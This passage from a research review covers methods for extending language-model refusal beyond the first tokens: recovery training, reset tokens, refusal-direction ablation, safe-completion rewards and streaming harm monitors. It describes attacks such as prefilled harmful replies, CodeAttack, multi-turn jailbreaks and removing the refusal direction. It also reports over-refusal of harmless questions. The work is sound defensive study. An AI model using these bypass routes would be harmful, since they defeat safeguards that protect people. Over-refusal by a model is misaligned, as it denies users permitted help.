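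A control experiment supports the idea that the safety gain comes from practice at recovering from flawed openings. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning in front of the same harmful queries, the model ended up less safe than with no insertion. It could earn its reward by continuing the safe reasoning it was given. The model was also less safe when every safety example began with a flawed opening than when an intermediate share did, apparently because it no longer practised starting safely by itself. Flawed openings of up to 500 words helped more than short ones, but 700-word openings worked less well.

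Here the model recovers in its reasoning, before it starts the answer. Even in the hardest test, where the researchers replaced the entire reasoning with a harmful version, the model still wrote the whole answer itself. The smaller model gave safe answers 98.1% of the time and the larger one 96.5%. Those are good results, but they are only weak evidence that a model could recover when it is already 300 words into a harmful answer.

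### Letting the model take text back

When a model refuses partway through a response, the reader still gets everything before the refusal. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a reset token. When the model writes this token, the software shows the user only what follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

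The training examples resemble recovery examples, but with the reset token between the harmful opening and the safe answer. The researchers tried different places to cut the harmful answer, rather than cutting at random, until Llama Guard 2 classified the opening as unsafe, so that it contained some evidence of harm. They then added two kinds of preference pairs. In one, the preferred response is a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response is the complete harmful answer. In the other, the preferred response is a safe answer, and the rejected response starts safely, resets and turns harmful.

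The models barely learned to reset from imitation alone. Llama 3 8B reset on about two of 1,033 harmful prompts (0.2%), and roughly 50 of its final answers were unsafe. Since the model had trained on harmful openings, this result counts somewhat against the view that examples are enough. However, the reset token was new to the model, and safety data made up only about a tenth of the training set.

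The improvement came with preference training, after which Llama 3 reset on 49.9% of the prompts and its rate of unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%.

It is less clear that these models were reacting to their own text. In one example from Zhang, Chi and colleagues, Llama 3 reset after writing only "Sure", when the only harm was in the query. They also report false alarms, where the model reset after a safe opening. The preference pairs may encourage these, because they penalize a reset only when a harmful answer follows, so they don't discourage a needless reset followed by a safe answer.

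On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first visible word by about a second and reduced useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this overhead and kept safety similar. Making it much less likely doubled the rate of unsafe answers, and anyone running an open-weight model can make the same change.

Deleting everything is also wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. The method in *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) goes back to a chosen point and replaces only the unsafe part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) notes that this method requires the model to first copy out the problematic passage, and instead proposes a token that specifies how far to go back. It also reports that an AI judge rated the general answers of a model trained on data made with the earlier method much worse than those of a standard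 model.

### Changing the training and keeping the data

If missing examples were the whole problem, changing the training method without adding such examples should achieve little. Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. Their full method, DeepRefusal, repeatedly removes the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf r}$ from the model's activations during fine-tuning, at random layers $l$ and tokens $t$:

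$$\mathbf h_t^{(l)}\leftarrow \mathbf h_t^{(l)}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{\mathbf r}\,(\hat{\mathbf r}^\top\mathbf h_t^{(l)}).$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, so at the preferred setting of $p=0.5$, the removal affects about a quarter of all layer-token combinations. The model still has to produce the refusal in the training data, so it has to learn ways of refusing that work without its usual signal. The training data also include refusals after harmful openings, and leaving these out shows how much they and the removal each contribute. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

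| Training | Prefilled text | CodeAttack | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 3.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% |
| Direction removal only | 83.7% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Direction removal without harmful openings in the training data gave no protection against prefilled text, but it did protect against CodeAttack. Training on harmful openings hardly affected CodeAttack. In this model, the two weaknesses therefore have different remedies, and only the weakness to prefilled text came from a lack of harmful completions in training. The CodeAttack result doesn't hold for every model, since the attack still succeeded against Mistral 73.5% of the time after the full method.

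HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues built on their finding that models represent harm while writing it, tries to make recognising harm and refusing occur together. It measures how closely the model's activations match the harmfulness and refusal directions, as cosines $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$. For harmful examples, its coupling loss is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{refuse}}),$$

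so each match costs nothing once it exceeds a margin $m$. With a margin of 0.3, for example, a model that represents a request as harmful (0.4) but barely prepares to refuse it (0.1) incurs a loss of 0.2, all of it from the refusal part. For harmless examples the loss penalises any positive match with either direction. HARC applies this both to the query and to the average over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms teach ordinary refusals and keep the model's predictions on harmless queries close to the original.

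Training with the loss lowered average success across four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 15.7% and 25.7%. CodeAttack was again the exception, falling only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss can only strengthen an existing harm signal, and that CodeAttack produces very little of one.

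HARC is weaker evidence about completions than its design suggests. All four attacks work through the query, and Chua and colleagues didn't test prefilled text. When they applied the coupling loss only to the query or only to the answer, each version was about as robust on average as the full method. Applying it to both mainly reduced false refusals.

Staged preference training also leaves the examples unchanged, but it orders them from easy to hard, both across the stages and within each one. Kumar and colleagues set this order by scoring whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe response in each preference pair. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers, the training suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the effect extended well past the opening. A better schedule can thus affect much more of the answer with the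 same examples. But prefill attacks still succeeded far more often than they did after recovery training in other models. Staged training makes harmful tokens less likely throughout the answer, but its data includes no refusals that begin partway through one.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the labels in public preference data often don't match the safety of the responses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 87.2% of the rejected responses they checked were safe, while in PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. Using these datasets unchanged may train a model against far fewer harmful completions than there are pairs, or may even reward harmful completions.

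Bach and colleagues attribute the gap to weak gradients at later positions. They turned their penalty on tokens favoured by the base model into a training method. The method also trains the model to imitate an exaggerated version of its own safety training, in which each token's score is 1.2 times the chat model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's. They report that this reduces attack success by 48% to 98%. But they apply the training partway through harmful answers, so it also supplies the contexts missing from the safety data, and the result fits both their explanation and the data explanation equally well.

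### What the remedies cost

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Chua and colleagues' comparison includes RepBend, an earlier method that alters a model's internal representations. It cut average attack success on Qwen to 1.9% but made the model refuse every harmless question in XSTest. Any reported gain in safety should therefore be accompanied by a count of false refusals.

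Decoupled Refusal Training at first raised false refusals on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Also training on 200 harmless questions that look harmful brought the rate back down to 18.0%. This raised average attack success from 8.8% to 13.2%, still far below the 70.6% under standard training. A general tendency to refuse therefore explains only a small part of the drop in attack success. However, the 200 questions came from XSTest, so false refusals may be more common on other kinds of borderline questions.

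Training on harmful openings doesn't have to make models refuse more harmless questions. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B, false refusals fell from 39.5% with ordinary refusals to 20.0% when some refusals followed harmful openings. Removing the refusal direction raised the rate again, to 28.5% at the preferred setting and 49.5% when it was removed everywhere. With HARC, Llama refused 3.5% of XSTest questions, compared with 10.9% for the original model, and Kumar and colleagues report rates near zero. The reinforcement learning method has a similar benefit because models practise recovering from both overcautious and unsafe reasoning.

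Lost ability seems to be a smaller problem. After recovery training, Llama 2's win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Llama 3 8B lost more with DeepRefusal, which lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, from 6.89 to 5.94. But training on ordinary refusals alone lowered that score to 6.27, and adding harmful openings left it at 6.28, so the openings caused no measurable loss on MT-Bench.

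The more obvious worry is that a model might learn to reproduce the harmful text. All the imitation methods here leave the harmful tokens out of the loss, which removes the direct pressure to do so. In Xie and colleagues' four models, harmful answers to plain requests stayed at 0.6% or below after training with harmful openings. The training still requires a source of harmful answers. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* used a Llama 3 model that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, while Zhang, Chi and colleagues instead reused unsafe responses from existing preference data.

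Making the protection last is harder. Qi and colleagues found that their model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned both on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety. About 160 harmful examples could undo HARC. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Gemma 2 on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10% after 50 steps.

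## Judging the completion instead of the query

Recovery examples need a supply of harmful answers, and further fine-tuning can quickly undo their effect. Other methods judge the model's answer instead of the user's query, so they need no training on harmful openings. A grader can score the whole answer during training, or a separate check can screen it before or while it reaches the user.

### Safe-completion training

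OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem of judging the query by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Its response depended on what the user seemed to want, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

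The first stage of the method is supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives a query along with OpenAI's written safety policy for that type of request. It can answer in full, give only general information that nobody could act on directly, or decline with a short reason and safer alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the query alone.

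The second stage is reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. One grader gives answer $i$ a safety score $s_i$, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score $h_i$ between 0 and 1, which also credits indirect help such as a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

$$r_i=h_i\,s_i.$$

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets the highest reward by being as helpful as the policy allows, whereas refusal training rewards it for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. The query still matters because both graders receive it, and under the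 policy the model should decline to give even general information if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used an AI grader to score the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

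In a second comparison, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. Since the controlled comparison showed no clear safety gain on malicious prompts, much of the 10-point improvement may not come from safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models learn the method better.

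Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the AI grader. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A safeguard that acted only on the first few tokens would do little to limit harm once the model had started answering. The milder failures suggest that GPT-5's safeguard also acts later in the answer, although its other differences from o3 could also explain them.

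### Which partial answers the model practises on

Safe-completion training has the same coverage problem as other reinforcement learning. It samples answers from the model itself, and the model rarely begins a harmful answer to an openly malicious request, so training includes few answers that start that way.

A refusal-trained model might decline a dual-use request at once, but a model with safe-completion training often starts a substantive answer and has to leave out the dangerous details as it writes. Its training therefore includes safety decisions made partway through an answer, though mostly after harmless text.

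The reward also gives the model little reason to recover from a serious mistake. If the first 50 tokens already contain a definite violation, the safety score is 0 whether the model then stops or writes another 500. In Young's terms, the answer has already passed its harm horizon. Milder violations can receive intermediate scores, so the model still has some incentive to stop before they get worse.

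Reasoning models have another chance to recover. The graders see only the final answer, so a model that plans something harmful in its reasoning but then gives a safe answer can still earn the full reward. Neither kind of practice shows how the model would continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. Yuan and colleagues let the models write every answer from the beginning, so it would be useful to repeat the controlled comparison with prefilled text.

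OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, report mixed results for GPT-5 and better results for a later model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. It attributes significant improvements on requests for illicit help to safe-completion training, but also reports significant declines on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual content and judged the violations to be low severity.

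OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as the main measure in its tests of difficult conversations, and applies it to the model's actions as well as its words. This matters for agents, which can do harm through a tool and then finish with a harmless message. On severe biology prompts, Astra's safety score was 0.998, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use biology prompts, it was 0.970, up from 0.911. Astra refused harmless prompts slightly more often than Sol.

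Astra's training also included jailbreak prompts written by attacker models. These could reduce the coverage problem, but only to the extent that the attacks succeed during training, and only if the reward favours stopping a harmful completion over finishing it.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Self-checking means prompting a model to judge whether text it has written is harmful. Phute and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own method, which inserts a new assistant header. After 500 tokens of prefilled text, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused unprompted, but it rejected 95.0% to 99.2% of the same answers when asked about them.

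The table compares this with two guard models, which are separate models trained to detect harmful text, and with a probe that reads Gemma's activations at an inserted header. The last two columns show how often each check wrongly flagged answers to harmless questions. MMLU is a general-knowledge test.

| Check | Caught, AdvBench | Caught, HEx-PHI | False alarms, MMLU | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
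| Gemma 2's own verdict | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 94.6% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Probe at an inserted header | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Gemma caught about as many harmful answers as the specialised guard models, but raised many more false alarms on XSTest. At least in this test, an inability to identify harmful text doesn't explain why it failed to stop.

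Self-checking failed on reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the long reasoning these models need before they can answer well. Probes still detected harm almost perfectly in a DeepSeek reasoning model, so the failure doesn't show that the models can't recognise it. A fairer test would give the model enough room to reason about its verdict.

Every check in the table also had access to the openly harmful query. A guard model could flag the conversation mostly because of the query, so the high scores don't measure how well these checks judge completions alone.

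Backtranslation, a defence from 2024, judges the completion without using the original query. A model reads the completion and guesses what query could have produced it. The software then submits the guessed query to the original model and withholds the completion if that model refuses. For example, if someone hides a request for burglary instructions inside a programming task, the answer may still make it obvious that the underlying question was how to break into a house.

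Backtranslation infers a query from the completion and judges that query instead, since refusal training covers queries much better than completions. This depends on the completion revealing what the user wanted. A bland 25-token opening would probably lead to an equally bland guess at the query, so the method seems better suited to checking finished answers than to intervening early in generation.

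### Separate labels for queries and completions

A completion can be safe when the query is harmful, as in a refusal, or harmful when the query is harmless. Moderation datasets that give each exchange a single label can't represent these cases properly. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore labels separately whether the query is harmful, whether the completion is harmful, and whether the completion is a refusal.

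Refusal needs its own label because a safe completion isn't necessarily a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), both correct instructions and a mistaken refusal are harmless. On a test with questions like this, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 90.8 out of 100 for detecting harmful completions, but only 64.1 for detecting refusals when the researchers counted every safe completion as a refusal. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

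Completions seem harder to judge than queries. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority verdict of human annotators on 500 items. The two matched on 92% of the query labels and 82% of the completion labels. The annotators also agreed with each other slightly less about harmful completions (0.50) than about harmful queries (0.55), on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

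The difference between people is small, so the ten-point drop for GPT-4 probably isn't due only to ambiguous cases. Completions may be harder to judge because they can mix useful instructions, warnings and partial refusals, while a query usually has one main aim. The percentages also depend on how common harmful items are in each task, so they don't precisely measure relative difficulty.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, make a similar point about models that take both images and text. Harmless inputs were clearly separate from harmful ones in the model's activations, even when the model had safely refused the harmful input. Harmful inputs are therefore fairly easy to detect, but a guardrail that blocks them also blocks many conversations that would have ended safely. Li and Zhan instead train their classifier to flag only harmful answers, and treat refusals and warnings as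 safe.

Even when queries and completions are labelled separately, a detector may not learn to judge the completion. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 exchanges. Of its 12,837 harmful completions, only 160 followed harmless queries. A rule that gave each completion the same label as its query would be right 78.5% of the time. The rare harmful completions that follow harmless queries best show whether a detector judges the completion itself.

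### Detectors that read an unfinished answer

Checking only finished answers means either delaying the whole answer or showing harmful text before removing it. A detector that runs during generation can stop a harmful answer sooner, but it has to decide with less information.

Li and colleagues found that a detector trained on complete answers was less accurate when it judged answers as they were being generated. Its average F1 score fell from 96.4 on whole answers to 93.2 on partial ones, mostly because of false alarms. When it flagged an answer as harmful, it was right 96.1% of the time with the full text and 89.1% with partial text.

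Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, trains on a harm label for every token. To create these labels, a language model identified harmful sentences, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful, leaving words such as prepositions unmarked. The rule is crude, since "house" in burglary instructions isn't harmful by itself, but it shows the detector which parts of an answer are harmful. The harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers.

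The monitor gives each token $j$ a harm score $c_j$. It stops the answer at token $i$ once at least $k$ tokens have reached a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbf{1}(c_j\ge\theta)\ge k.$$

The sum counts the tokens flagged so far. A higher $k$ produces fewer false alarms but lets more harmful text through. During training, the monitor also learns to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful, which helps it anticipate harm before the answer is finished.

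Li and colleagues' monitor reached an F1 score above 95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of an answer. In a 500-token answer, that is 90 tokens, which the user may already have seen. They also used the monitor's token labels in safety training, and report a higher harmlessness score than with DPO. Unlike a single score for the whole answer, token labels can show where the model should have stopped.

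A probe can also be faster than a guard model. Zhang and colleagues found that a guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer because it had to process all the text itself. Their probe took about 25 milliseconds at any length because it reused the chat model's existing computations. OpenAI adopted a related approach for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whose activation classifiers monitor the model in sensitive domains and can stop unsafe answers during generation.

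*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict whether the final answer will be harmful from the model's activations after one token. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B to one test set, it was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3Guard and 67.4% for Llama Guard 3, two guard models that saw the query and the first ten tokens of the answer. Labelling every answer harmless would have been right 60.5% of the time, so the guard models did only modestly better than that baseline with ten tokens.

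Some of ForeSight's larger gains rest on very few cases. On the same test set with Qwen3 8B, its F1 score was 83.1, against 49.7 for a classifier trained on the first ten tokens, yet both had an accuracy of 98.9%. Those numbers are consistent with a test set of 94 answers with a single harmful one, which ForeSight caught and the other classifier missed. ForeSight also transferred poorly to new benchmarks. With Llama, its F1 scores were between 64 and 79 on the benchmark it was trained on, but averaged between 42 and 59 on the others.

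ForeSight's partial success still fits the evidence for shallow alignment. After one token, the activations already reflect whether the model has started a refusal, which usually determines the rest of the completion. ForeSight may therefore mostly detect whether the model will refuse or comply. It can't detect a completion that turns harmful 200 tokens later, which would require a monitor that keeps checking the completion.

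### An explicit decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend* accepts that the start of a completion has an unusually strong influence and puts a safety decision there. The model first assesses in writing what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes a decision, such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. This judges the conversation rather than the reply, but the model has to consider the consequences of helping before it replies.

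The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message looks dangerous. In its simplest version, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the last decision matches the known label of the conversation and 0 otherwise, so no grader has to judge whether the reply is harmful. The model must also reply to earn the reward, because otherwise it could write REFUSE and stop.

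The table shows the results for this version. The "format only" rows show untrained models instructed to assess and decide. The first results column averages five sets of multi-turn tests, and the second covers only the set of attacks written by people.

| Model | Safe, average | Safe, human attacks | Refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
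| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, format only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

The instructions alone helped Qwen considerably and Llama a little, while training greatly improved both. False refusals on XSTest doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen after training, though the paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest. Both trained models also refused more than half of a second set of harmless questions.

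The decision line mattered more than the assessment. When the researchers trained Llama without a decision line, using an AI judge for the reward, it became less safe on every test set and did worse against human attacks than the original model. Removing the assessment did much less damage and mainly increased false refusals.

The researchers also replaced the model's decision with their own on 104 harmful conversations. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models completely safe. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies. So the decision line affects what follows, but a trained model can also refuse in the reply itself. The reward only checked the label, but the training updates also covered the reply's tokens, which may explain the extra protection.

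These results show that developers can move the main refusal decision from the first word of the reply, where it comes in ordinary refusal training, to the end of a short analysis. By then the model has had more opportunity to work out what the user is asking for in a disguised conversation, but it hasn't yet written any of the harmful answer.

To test how long the decision's influence lasts, the researchers forced the decision line to read REFUSE and then prefilled the beginning of a harmful reply. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection in the untrained models. The trained Llama held up well against short openings and weakened gradually as the openings got longer, but the trained Qwen did little better than its untrained version against longer ones. *ShallowDefend* assumes that attackers control only the user's turns, and someone who could write the start of the reply could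 also write COMPLY on the decision line.
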